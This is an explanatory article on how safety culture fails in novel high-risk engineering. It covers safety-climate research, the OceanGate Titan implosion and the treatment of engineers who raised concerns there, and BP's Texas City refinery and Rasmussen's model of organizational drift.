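# How safety culture breaks down in new high-risk engineering, and what happens to staff who raise concerns

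## What is safety culture, and does it prevent accidents?

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with cost or schedule. The term comes from the nuclear industry, but accident investigators, regulators and managers now apply it to airlines, hospitals, oil companies and space agencies. They usually use it to explain why an organization with trained engineers and written procedures took a risk that some of its staff had noticed.

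Safety culture matters most when a machine is both dangerous and new. Its builders have little experience for judging what is safe, so much depends on what their leaders will fund, which tests they accept and how they treat engineers who object. Similar questions now come up about frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Researchers have not settled whether a good safety culture prevents accidents. They have found a modest link between better safety culture and fewer ordinary workplace injuries. For rare disasters, the evidence comes mostly from investigations of single cases, by people who already knew the outcome.

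### A term from Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary report on the Chernobyl accident review meeting. The panel left the term's meaning open and gave no guidance on how to assess a safety culture. It tried to address both gaps in the IAEA report *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. The report defined safety culture as the traits and attitudes, of an organization and of the people in it, that make safety at nuclear plants "an overriding priority" and give each safety issue as much attention as its importance deserves.

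The agency's 2016 definition, reproduced in the radiation-protection glossary ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), is almost the same as the original, except that it refers to "protection and safety" in general rather than to nuclear plants. In a follow-up report, the IAEA (1998) observed that the definition was widely known, but that nobody had adequately summarized how to apply it.

INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework, which is management's responsibility, and the response of staff who work within it. The framework includes a policy statement making plain that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary, enough experienced people to do the work "without undue haste or pressure", and, in large organizations, an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. Staff are expected to have a questioning attitude, because the panel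 thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. The panel also expected every company to say it did all this already, so it added an appendix of questions for organizations to ask themselves.

### What surveys of staff can measure

Researchers can't observe shared priorities directly, so they measure safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about the priority safety gets. Surveys typically cover whether managers value safety, whether training and rewards support it, and whether the workload leaves time to work safely. Researchers can score each worker's answers separately or, where members of a group broadly agree, average their answers into a group score.

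Safety climate and safety culture can differ. Shop-floor staff may truthfully report that their supervisors insist on helmets and guardrails, but not know that someone three levels up has decided to skip a test.

The figures in this research are more mixed than the usual favorable summary suggests. For example, He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, read the earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) as showing that climate is "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". Most of the figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. A negative correlation here means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents.

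*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) drew on 90 studies of workers including hospital staff, steelworkers and fishermen. A worker's own view of the safety climate correlated at −.14 with accidents and injuries, across 27 results and 27,639 people. For groups, the correlation was −.39, from 13 results covering 421 groups. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 2% for individuals and 15% for groups. The group result is respectable for a survey, but it rests on much less data.

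There is some reason to trust the group result. In studies of individuals, workers supplied 92% of the measures of safety, so someone with a negative outlook could produce a correlation by answering every question negatively. Group studies relied much more on official records. Where they used medical or regulatory records of injuries, the correlation was −.42, stronger than the −.21 from workers' own reports, although the latter figure is based on only two results. Christian and colleagues also looked at work pressure, which includes production pressure, meaning pressure from deadlines, budgets or competitors to go ahead before safety questions are settled. Groups under more pressure had more accidents, with a correlation of .33, but that figure comes from only three results covering 103 groups. Among individuals the correlation was a negligible .07.

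### Which came first, the climate or the accident?

Most of these studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, and many compared a survey with injuries that had already happened. That design cannot show that a poor climate caused the injuries, because the injuries could have lowered the survey scores. A worker who sees a colleague break a limb may well decide that managers care less than they had seemed to, and so rate the climate lower on the next survey.

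Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, examined both whether safety climate predicts later injuries and whether injuries predict later climate. Group climate correlated at −.24 with later injuries (11 results, combined sample of about 450), and injuries correlated at −.29 with later climate (10 results, combined sample of 251). The team called the difference very small, which is right given the sample sizes. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which mixed individual and group studies, found that climate correlated more strongly with later accidents (−.33) than with earlier ones (−.22). The fairest reading is that climate and injuries influence each other and that nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

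The same analysis gives reasons for caution about calling the link between safety climate and later injuries "robust". After allowing for chance, the likely range of the link ran from −.65 to +.18, so in some workplaces a good climate score may not predict fewer injuries. The link also weakened with longer follow-up. Many questionnaires asked how dangerous the job was, which depends on the type of work, such as oil drilling or firefighting, and reveals little about the employer's priorities. These questions inflated the link between past injuries and climate scores, because dangerous work leads to both injuries and worried answers.

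Staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries more reliably than the other parts of the climate score. The correlation was −.30 across 10 results, and the likely range stayed below zero. Perceptions of safety procedures showed no such link, though this finding comes from only four small samples. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) reached a compatible result by comparing the demands that jobs place on workers with the resources that help workers cope. The most important demand differed between industries, but a supportive environment explained the most variance in all of them.

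Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers may leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported. Some fear discipline, and others don't want to lose a bonus. If workers are most afraid to report injuries where the safety climate is worst, the most dangerous workplaces will look safer in the records than they are, and the true correlation could be larger than the published one.

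### Injured workers and failed systems

These studies mostly count injuries to individual workers, such as falls, cuts and burns, and the time off work they cause. The disasters that made safety culture famous were system failures, in which the machine or plant itself breaks down, as when a reactor overheats or a pressure hull collapses. Such failures can kill people who made no mistake.

Workplace injuries and system failures have only partly overlapping causes. Careful habits, protective equipment and attentive supervisors prevent many injuries. System failures more often start with a wrong assumption in the design, a deferred inspection or a decision to proceed despite weak test results, and the people who make those choices may never work near the hazard. A refinery can cut its injury rate every year while corrosion thins a pipe that nobody has paid to inspect, and its managers may take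 the falling injury rate as proof that the plant is sound.

System failures are too rare for anyone to correlate them with survey scores. The studies that Christian and colleagues pooled include 209 staff at a nuclear power plant, but the outcomes were those workers' own reports of their injuries and whether they followed safety rules, so it would be a mistake to apply the −.39 to reactor accidents. The finding about management commitment is the most likely to apply to system failures, since managers also control inspection budgets and launch dates, but this is an inference from how organizations work, and no one has measured it in these data.

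### Cause or label?

For disasters, then, the case for safety culture rests on investigations, and sociologists have criticized that evidence. Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counted over 2,250 articles that used the phrase between 2000 and 2007, against 570 references in the previous decade and none before 1980. Much of that discussion followed accidents. Inferring a bad culture from a crash and then using that culture to explain the crash is circular reasoning.

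Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, raises a further objection in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She distinguishes three ideas of culture in writing about safety: an attitude that causes behavior, something managers can engineer, and something that emerges from everything people in an organization do, including their conflicts. She favors the third, in which nobody can adjust culture directly. On her account, the first two hide differences of power and interest. An executive who sets a budget and a technician who works within it do not share one culture in any useful sense, yet programs to improve "the culture" tend to target the technician. She sees this as a return to blaming individuals, a habit that insurance, compensation schemes and regulation had partly displaced by spreading the cost of industrial accidents across society. Talk of culture also reassures the public that a hazardous technology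 is manageable, when doing without the technology might be better.

Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) worry about the concept itself, arguing that researchers who narrow culture to safety alone risk losing the analytic rigor it has in anthropology and sociology. In 1989, researchers already wanted to know how managers could "change and improve existing safety cultures" (quoted in Le Coze, 2019, *How safety culture can make us think*).

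Defenders can answer the charge of circularity with evidence that predates the accident. Dated budgets, minutes, test reports and organization charts show whether managers paid for an inspection, whether anyone outside the project could stop it, and what happened to the last engineer who tried. INSAG-4 took this approach long before Silbey wrote. It concedes that attitudes are intangible and proposes judging them by their tangible results. Several of the things it lists, such as staffing, funding and reporting lines, are what Silbey says the word "culture" conceals. Yet the IAEA report also contains evidence for her argument. Its introduction traces nearly all problems at a nuclear plant to "human error" and concludes that individuals "carry heavy responsibility".

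Dated records of decisions can show that leaders repeatedly put schedule ahead of safety, but they cannot show by themselves that this caused the accident. Other organizations may have made the same choices and avoided an accident by luck, and no commission investigates those cases. An investigator still has to connect a particular decision to the part that failed. "Culture" is a fair name for the pattern of decisions if that connection exists. Without it, the word adds nothing to the physical explanation, and using it can excuse the people who controlled the budget.

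### What changes when the design is new

Decisions made beforehand matter even more for an unprecedented machine, because most of the usual checks on them are weak or absent. The makers of an ordinary airliner can consult decades of flights and failures, while the builders of a new kind of vessel may have only a few dozen trips to learn from. If a vehicle completes 20 trips without failing, and every trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of failure per trip could still be as high as nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Past success is an even poorer guide if each trip slightly weakens the structure.

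Engineering codes have the same gap because committees write them largely from experience, including experience of failure, so a new material or principle of operation may fall outside every existing rule. Outside experts are scarce too, since the people who understand the technology best tend to work for the company building it. The design team then becomes the main judge of its own work, while its jobs and its investors' money depend on a favorable assessment. Under those conditions, the team can easily fall into what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known departure from a design's requirements because nothing has gone wrong yet.

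Independent review is the standard remedy, and it fits Silbey's suggestion that rival centers of power can make technology safer. In certification, a regulator or a body it authorizes formally finds that a design meets set safety requirements. In classification, which serves a similar purpose for ships and submersibles, an independent society such as DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping reviews a vessel's design, construction and upkeep against published rules. Both require rules that reviewers can apply, and a company may be free to operate without such review, as OceanGate did with the Titan submersible.

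In an established industry, an inspector or a rival manufacturer may find a fault that a frightened employee keeps quiet about, but with a new machine, that employee may be the only person who understands the fault and has no stake in overlooking it. Safety voice means telling someone who could act about a perceived danger, and safety listening is how those in authority respond, including whether they act. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organization. Retaliation is the harm an employer does to someone for raising a concern, by dismissing, demoting, suing or excluding them. Laws against retaliation protect only some reports.

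## What went wrong at OceanGate?

On June 18, 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. They included the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that operated Titan. OceanGate had built much of the pressure hull, the sealed chamber that holds the occupants, from carbon fiber.

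Two US investigations followed. The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation heard 26 witnesses in public and reported in August 2025 on the company's engineering, management and dealings with regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, concentrated on the wreckage and the dive data. Its report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), is more careful than the Coast Guard's on how the hull failed. Rush could not testify. His views are preserved in recordings, letters and public statements, but several of the most damaging remarks attributed to him are known only from former staff, including one he had fired.

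### A hull of carbon fiber and glue

The nine other submersibles able to dive below 4,000 meters hold two or three people each, and builders of such craft have traditionally used steel or titanium. Rush wanted a vessel that could seat five and was light enough to launch from many kinds of chartered ships, so he chose carbon fiber, which is very strong for its weight. OceanGate made a cylinder about eight feet long with walls five inches thick, glued a titanium ring to each end and bolted a titanium dome to each ring.

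Carbon fiber is proven mainly in structures that stretch it, such as an airliner's fuselage, which cabin air pushes outward. Deep water squeezes a hull from every side, and the Marine Board found that the material had no established record under that kind of load. Steel and titanium usually deform before they break, which gives some warning, but carbon fibers bend very little before they snap, and the damaged area stays weaker afterward. The strength of the finished wall also depends on the direction of the fibers and on how well workers laid and cured them, so a calculation that assumes a perfect cylinder can greatly overestimate that strength.

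Repeated dives make prediction harder still. Each dive loads and unloads the hull, which can make a small void left over from manufacture grow into a delamination, a separation between layers. The separated layers buckle much more easily than the intact wall because bending stiffness rises with the cube of thickness. A five-inch wall that splits into one-inch and four-inch layers, free to slide over each other, keeps only about half its stiffness (1³ + 4³ = 65, against 5³ = 125). This calculation is idealized, because water pressure presses the layers together, but it illustrates how a hull can lose much of its strength without losing any material.

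Boeing had described many of these difficulties in a 2013 feasibility study for OceanGate. Its engineers thought a carbon fiber hull was technically possible but were unsure how the glued joints between composite and titanium would perform, and they recommended more research. The Marine Board found no indication that OceanGate tested those joints comprehensively. Boeing's design had a seven-inch wall with some fibers running diagonally. OceanGate built a five-inch wall with fibers running only around and along the cylinder, and nobody the investigators interviewed could explain why it had left out the diagonal ones.

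The forward dome held an acrylic window of unusual shape, thick in the middle and thinner toward the edge. The manufacturer would certify it only to 1,000 meters because nobody had studied that shape thoroughly. OceanGate nonetheless sent passengers to the Titanic, nearly four times as deep. The window had reached the wreck 13 times before the accident, and neither investigation identified it as the part that failed.

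### Rush's case against classification

OceanGate planned to have the Titan classed, and according to the company's first director of engineering, Rush paid for the process himself. The company abandoned the plan in 2018. The engineer recalled that Rush was under heavy pressure for funding and thought classification would take too long. An outside expert who raised the matter with Rush said Rush had called it "too expensive" and "not doable."

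Publicly, OceanGate argued in a 2019 blog post that classification could not ensure safety by itself, because surveyors visit once a year at best and do not check whether a crew follows its procedures on each dive. Rush also claimed that classification societies impeded innovation and that regulators were not up to his technical level. He told CBS in 2021 that he had "broken some rules" to make the Titan.

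Classification does not supervise daily operations, as the blog post said, so a company needs careful operations as well as classification. OceanGate's operations were not careful. In 2021 the crew was securing the 3,500-pound forward dome with only four of its 18 bolts to save time. When the launch platform came down hard on the support ship's deck, the bolts sheared and the dome fell off with people inside the submersible.

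Rush's argument about innovation was stronger, but it did not justify avoiding an independent check of the hull. Although no recognized standard covered carbon fiber hulls for submersibles, classification societies had a process for proving new technology, and all nine of the other deep-diving submersibles met the rules of a classification society or a navy. Coast Guard guidance from 1993 also set an outdated depth limit of 150 feet for inspected passenger submersibles. Industry leaders told the Marine Board that this limit was stifling new ventures, and the board accepted that it might have encouraged operators like OceanGate to go without approval.

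OceanGate also kept the Titan away from government inspectors. US law requires inspection of any submersible that carries a paying passenger. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists," gave them optional chores, and never registered the Titan in any country or had it inspected. It had asked about registering in the Bahamas, but the authorities there required classification and never heard from the company again. An employee who served in the Coast Guard Reserve testified that he had warned Rush the planned dives would be illegal. By his account, Rush replied that he would operate in international waters and would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard became a problem. The employee resigned from OceanGate.

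### Lochridge's report and the outside warnings

David Lochridge joined OceanGate in 2016 and became its director of marine operations. Both reports identify him only by his job title. In January 2018 he gave Rush and the other directors a quality control inspection report on the first full-size hull. He described "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in the end pieces machined off the carbon fiber cylinder, as well as excess glue and other defects. He later told investigators that he had raised design problems many times before and that the engineering department had ignored him.

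Rush recorded his January 19 meeting with Lochridge. He agreed that the company had hired Lochridge for his attention to detail and safety, then called Lochridge's view of how to proceed "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take." He added that he would not force people to join his "religion." OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

Lochridge was right about the condition of the material. After the accident, the NTSB examined a trimmed end of the same cylinder and found multiple delaminations and voids. However, OceanGate scrapped that hull before it went to the Titanic, so his report was not a prediction of the 2023 failure.

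Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. He told an OSHA investigator that the cut-off sections were "like Swiss cheese." OceanGate then sued him, alleging among other things that he had breached a nondisclosure agreement, and he dropped the complaint. OSHA therefore never ruled on whether his dismissal was retaliation.

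The Marine Board criticized OSHA for failing to investigate in time, and both OSHA and the Coast Guard for poor coordination. OSHA normally wrote to the Coast Guard when it opened and closed such cases, but neither its investigator nor the Coast Guard officer in charge of local inspections could recall any contact about this one. The board called this a missed opportunity, since early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic plans. That is plausible but uncertain, because the Coast Guard had little expertise in submersibles and Rush had already said he intended to operate outside its jurisdiction. Still, the company had barely begun diving in the first hull at the time of the complaint, and an inspector could have started from Lochridge's written list of defects.

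In March 2018, members of the submersibles committee of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern" about the Titan and the planned expedition. Dozens of people in the industry signed it. They warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic" and urged Rush to follow classification rules. The society never formally sent the letter because its directors thought the bylaws did not allow it. A draft still reached Rush, who phoned the committee's chairman to complain. OceanGate had used a classification society's name on its website, which it later changed to describe the Titan as experimental.

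The University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory had already withdrawn from the project. In 2017, its staff had objected to unproven materials in the housings for the thruster controls, but Rush and his director of engineering dismissed their concerns. Outsiders could refuse to help OceanGate or to let it use their names, but they had no power to stop a dive.

### One cracked hull and one untested design

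OceanGate took the first hull to the Bahamas and tested it as deep as 4,000 meters. In April 2019, people aboard heard cracking sounds. An experienced submersible operator on one of the dives traced most of the noise to one part of the hull and warned Rush that a defect there could worsen under pressure and end in disaster. Rush chose to keep diving and gather more data.

Within weeks, a pre-dive inspection revealed a crack, which examiners traced to a delamination beneath the surface. OceanGate's first director of engineering testified that he told Rush the hull was "done" and refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, which customers had already booked. OceanGate dismissed him shortly afterward. He alleges Rush told him that two company directors wanted someone to take responsibility and that it would not be Rush.

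The expedition did not go ahead, and OceanGate retired the hull after later laboratory tests. In a letter to customers, the company blamed the cancellation on the withdrawal of its support ship and did not mention the crack. The engineer's refusal is the clearest case at OceanGate of an internal objection stopping a dangerous dive. He lost his job over it, even though he had the authority to withhold his signature and could point to physical damage.

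OceanGate then redesigned the cylinder. The NTSB compared what engineers had calculated for both designs with what happened when OceanGate built and tested them.

| What OceanGate tested | Calculated implosion depth of the design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-third scale model, first design, 2016 | 13,200 m | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| First full-size hull, 2018–2019 | 13,200 m | Cracked after test dives to 4,000 m; scrapped |
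| One-third scale model, second design, July 2020 | 7,500 m | Imploded at 2,800 m |
| Another model of the second design, August 2020 | 7,500 m | Staff stopped the test at 2,500 m, with failure approaching |
| Final full-size hull, 2021 | 7,500 m | Survived a pressure test to 4,200 m |

The engineers blamed the 2020 failures on wrinkles in the carbon fiber. To reduce them, they began building the wall as five one-inch layers, curing each one before adding the next, with a film of adhesive in between. This was a reasonable idea, but OceanGate went straight to a full-size hull without making another model. The NTSB later examined pieces trimmed from that hull and found that it still had wrinkles, some of which workers had ground flat. The new method had also left voids in the adhesive, which were largest between the first and second layers and between the third and fourth. In the wreckage,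 the wall had separated at those two places.

The pressure test in 2021 took the final hull to the equivalent of 4,200 meters, only about 9% deeper than the Titanic. OceanGate had originally wanted a hull that would last 10,000 dives and was rated to 6,000 meters with a safety factor of 2.25, which implies a failure depth of 13,500 meters. The test showed that a new hull could survive 4,200 meters, but neither the test nor the 13 trips to the wreck that followed could establish how much deeper the hull could go or how many dives it would last. To find out, OceanGate would have had to load hulls of this type repeatedly and test some until they failed, which it never did.

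Sea trials in Washington State did little to test the final hull, which made 11 dives there, none deeper than 170 meters. Its first deep dives were on the 2021 Titanic expedition. The Marine Board found that the cumulative dive count OceanGate gave customers included 49 dives made with the scrapped hull.

### The monitoring system and dive 80

Rush answered doubts about the hull with a monitoring system meant to warn the pilot before the hull failed. Eight acoustic sensors picked up the small cracking sounds that carbon fiber makes under stress, and strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed. If the software counted 30 sounds above a set threshold during a dive, the pilot saw a yellow warning. At 50, the warning turned red and the pilot was supposed to abort. The count reset to zero before each dive.

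OceanGate based the warning levels on the first hull and the scale models, which it had made by different methods. It had never recorded a hull with five bonded layers failing, so it did not know what sounds would come before an implosion. Three of the eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive.

On July 15, 2022, as the Titan was coming up from the wreck on dive 80, passengers and the crew of a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of acoustic activity, and some of the strain readings jumped. People on the ship attributed the bang to the hull shifting in its metal cradle. According to the NTSB, Rush inspected the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan returned to the wreck twice that month and made a third, shallower dive.

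OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. NTSB investigators plotted the same readings against depth. Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so the strain on an intact hull should rise in a nearly straight line, and up to dive 80 it did. On the next three dives, the line from some gauges curved near the surface and straightened farther down. The investigators took this as a sign of delamination, the separation of layers in the hull. Separated layers move differently under low pressure, but deep water squeezes them together until they respond much like an intact wall. The alarm did not detect the change because it counted sounds, and the later dives never produced the pattern that would have triggered it.

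The two investigations differ on why OceanGate kept diving. The NTSB found that the company's analysis was flawed and that it failed to identify the damage. The Marine Board agreed that nobody at OceanGate had the expertise to interpret the strain data, but it said there was a simpler warning. OceanGate's own dive log clearly showed that the hull, which had gone quiet during the 2021 expedition, became much noisier in 2022. Rush had said more than once that if a quiet hull started making noise again, it would give ample warning of danger.

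Lack of expertise can explain why OceanGate never plotted the graph and so missed the bend in it, but not why the company ignored the signal its chief executive had told people to trust. At least one person, a contractor on the 2022 expedition, raised concerns about the bang and about navigation with an OceanGate director. By her account, the director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset." The company sent her home before her contract ended.

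### Money, winter storage and the last dive

OceanGate was running out of money. Customers often paid years in advance, and the company spent their fees on operations as they came in, so when it canceled a dive, it still owed those customers but had no cash to refund them. Between June 2022 and May 2023, Rush advanced the company $1.85 million. The third and last director of engineering testified that OceanGate asked employees to go without pay for a time and promised to pay them later. He left in early 2023 because, he said, "the safety was being compromised way too much."

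After the 2022 expedition, OceanGate left the Titan uncovered in a parking lot in St. John's, Newfoundland, while it looked for a way to avoid Canadian import taxes. The storage yard offered a protective cover for $1,750, but OceanGate reportedly did not respond, even after a reminder in September. The submersible stayed outside until February 2023, in temperatures as low as 1.4°F (−17°C). A specialist from the American Bureau of Shipping told the Marine Board that a carbon fiber hull should be kept indoors, with controlled temperature and humidity.

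For 2023, the company chartered a cheaper support ship, the Polar Prince. The previous ship had carried the Titan on deck, where engineers worked on it almost around the clock between dives. The Polar Prince towed it on a floating platform instead, for about 2,900 nautical miles in all, and the crew could barely inspect or repair it at sea. The last director of engineering gave this plan as a further reason for leaving, because he did not think he could work safely on a pitching platform or ask his staff to do so.

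Investigators do not know how much winter storage and towing damaged the hull. The NTSB reasoned that the delaminated hull had survived two more trips to the wreck after dive 80, so something must have weakened it further before the accident. Water could have seeped into the wall and frozen, or waves could have shaken the hull during the tow, but the agency described the additional damage as "of unknown origin." The Marine Board concluded that outdoor storage had compromised the hull. The NTSB's more cautious wording is easier to defend because OceanGate had never studied the effects of freezing or towing.

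Bad weather and technical problems spoiled the season's first missions, and none of the dives went deeper than 10 meters. The dive on June 18 was therefore the hull's first under real pressure in 11 months. The monitoring system worked only during dives, so it could not detect any damage done over the winter or under tow until the Titan was descending. At 10:47 a.m. the Titan's crew reported dropping two weights, a routine step to slow the descent. The Titan imploded seconds later at a depth of about 3,350 meters.

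### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was OceanGate's inadequate engineering process, which never established how strong or durable the hull was. It said the company's faulty analysis of the monitoring data contributed, as did weak US and international rules. According to the NTSB, a damaged part of the hull's cylinder buckled and its layers peeled apart. The Marine Board was less certain where the failure began. It said the failure started in either the carbon fiber near the forward end or an adhesive joint there.

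The Marine Board listed a toxic workplace among its eight primary causes, finding that OceanGate used the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage people from raising safety concerns. It also found that Rush dominated the company's directors, who gave the business credibility but did little to check him, and that he overruled the mission directors who were supposed to be able to cancel a dive. Four of the 155 pages in the company's safety manual covered diving. The manual provided for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the job. The NTSB recorded many of the same complaints but did not include culture in its probable cause.

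Witnesses disagreed about the culture. Employees on the last expedition told investigators that safety was a priority, and an electrical engineer said the company encouraged people to speak up. But those employees said the biggest hazard was the small boats that ferried people to the towed platform. OceanGate seems to have taken workplace injuries more seriously than system failures. Most of the people who criticized the design had left by 2023, so the remaining staff were likely to give a more favorable account.

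The Marine Board linked the firings to the 2023 dive through the post of director of engineering. The first director had blocked an expedition by refusing to sign off, and because the post was vacant in 2023, there was no director who might do the same. The board concluded that Rush left it vacant to protect the expedition, but that is an inference about his motives. OceanGate was asking staff to forgo their pay and may simply have been unable to hire. A new director might not have refused either, since OceanGate had a director of engineering in July 2022 and still dived three more times after the bang.

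There is stronger evidence that staff in general were discouraged from raising concerns. OceanGate had dismissed two senior people soon after they challenged the hull, one of them days after a meeting at which Rush explained the disagreement in front of other staff. Anyone who noticed a problem in 2023 had reason to expect the same treatment. If Rush had survived, the Marine Board would have recommended referring him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution for negligence causing death at sea.

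### Recommendations and changes since

The first changes were to how the agencies handle complaints like Lochridge's. According to the Marine Board, by August 2025 OSHA was sending every report under the Seaman's Protection Act to a Coast Guard mailbox that duty officers monitor, and the Coast Guard had set up procedures for tracking and answering them. The two agencies had also held joint training for senior investigators. The board also wanted a formal agreement on how the agencies share evidence and what happens when a hazard needs immediate action while OSHA is still investigating.

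The board's other recommendations would close the gaps OceanGate used. Any submersible that an American company builds, owns or operates would have to meet a recognized classification society's standards if it carries anyone besides its owner. The Coast Guard would stop exempting submersibles from inspection as research vessels, a status OceanGate had used for its earlier craft while selling seats on them. Operators would have to file a dive plan and an emergency plan that works at the full depth of the water. The board also asked the Coast Guard to revise its 1993 guidance with the industry's help and to set out a clear path for certifying novel designs, which would address Rush's fairest complaint.

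The NTSB published its report on October 15, 2025 (Ali, Sweeney and Deliso, 2025, *NTSB blames OceanGate's 'inadequate engineering process' for Titan implosion in final report*). It asked the Coast Guard to commission an expert study of passenger-carrying and other crewed submersibles and then write regulations based on it, seeking new powers from Congress if necessary. Investigators in both inquiries also want the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, to make its voluntary guidelines for passenger submersibles mandatory. A US rule alone would not bind a foreign company diving in international waters, where the Titan made all its trips to the wreck.

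## Why do leaders cut or resist spending on safety?

According to one expert, Stockton Rush called classification "too expensive." Few executives say this so plainly, and many who cut safety spending believe their operation is safe. A precaution has a definite price that comes out of this year's budget, while the accident it prevents might have happened years later, to people the company would never meet.

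Some of the best evidence on how managers weigh safety against cost comes from BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. For its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents, including budgets, audits and emails that managers had written before the explosion.

### Why prevention looks like a bad buy

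The benefits of safety spending are hard to see. A test that finds nothing looks like wasted money. If it finds a flaw, engineers fix it, and nobody can show that the flaw would have killed anyone. Years without a disaster then make the spending seem unnecessary. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion and former Secretary of State James Baker chaired, warned that time without an accident can breed complacency, until people "forget to be afraid." In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager had told colleagues that process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, was easy to ignore because such events were so infrequent.

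Cutting safety spending also saves money before it does any harm. A manager who postpones an inspection improves this year's accounts, while the pipe may take five years to fail. The Texas City refinery had five plant managers from 2001 to 2003 alone, so whoever made the saving had usually moved on before any harm occurred. Injuries and overspending counted against managers immediately, but the Telos Group, a consultancy that surveyed 1,080 employees there in late 2004, reported that managers found it more acceptable to save on equipment "because the consequences might occur later, on someone else's watch."

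A company that believes it is watching safety closely may be measuring the wrong thing. In July 2004, the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment there rose from 399 a year to 607. Injuries can fall while plant failures rise, because the two often have different causes. BP based bonuses partly on the injury rate. It had also based them on how promptly staff completed process safety tasks, but dropped that measure in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the decline to the change in bonuses.

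Leaders facing deadlines favor progress they can show. An investor can watch a demonstration or count dives, but cannot see that the chance of a failure has halved. OceanGate, short of money, counted a scrapped hull's dives in the total it gave customers. Production schedules put the same pressure on established businesses. Late in a maintenance shutdown at BP's Texas City refinery, workers found that a pipe had thinned. Managers restarted the unit without repairing the pipe, which ruptured in March 2004 and caused a $30 million fire. BP's own investigators blamed an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget." The evidence on production schedules is better than that on investors' deadlines. OceanGate is the only example of the latter here, and a rather extreme one.

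### An illustrative calculation

A sensible manager can turn down a test that is well worth buying. To use invented figures, suppose a new machine has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the flaw will certainly cause a $500 million accident if nobody finds it. A test would catch the flaw 80% of the time. The test therefore has a 4% chance of preventing the accident (0.05 × 0.80), which makes it worth $20 million to society as a whole (0.04 × $500 million). If the test costs $5 million, someone should pay for it.

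The company may save money by skipping the $5 million test if victims, insurers and taxpayers would absorb most of the loss. If the company would bear only $50 million, the test is worth $2 million to it (0.04 × $50 million), less than its price. The test pays for itself only if the company expects to bear at least $125 million, a quarter of the loss.

| Who decides, and on what assumption | Value of the test to them | Buys it for $5 million? |
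|---|---|---|
| Society, bearing the full $500 million | $20 million | Yes |
| A company that would bear $50 million | $2 million | No |
| A company that would bear everything but puts the chance of a flaw at 0.5% | $2 million | No |
| A manager who will stay two years, when the accident is equally likely in any of the next ten and the company would bear everything | $4 million | No |

The remedy depends on why a company refuses to spend on safety. If it expects others to pay for an accident, heavier legal liability would change its mind, but only if it had the money to pay. A small firm can lose no more than it owns, and OceanGate could not even refund its customers. Liability does little to change a company that sincerely underestimates the danger. That company needs someone independent to estimate it. If a manager is about to leave, the company would have to tie the manager's pay to what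 happens after the departure.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Most organizations become dangerous through many small decisions by different people, but the calculation treats safety as a single purchase. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) draws on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to describe how these small decisions make an organization dangerous.

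Rasmussen pictured the way people work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work toward the safety boundary. People also constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. The two steady pressures turn this random movement into a drift, and an ordinary variation eventually carries the work past the safety boundary.

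People fail to notice the drift partly because dangerous systems have several layers of protection. If one lapses, the others hold and nothing visible happens, so the lapse becomes normal practice. How far one department can safely cut back depends on which protections other departments have already let lapse. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had allowed excess passengers and overloaded trucks, moved the ship to a port with a different type of berth, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the business economically, and none could see the whole operation.

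Rasmussen doubted some of the usual remedies. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they last. Wider safety margins tend to disappear because people adapt by working closer to the new limit. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practice near it. He thought working close to a known limit could be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

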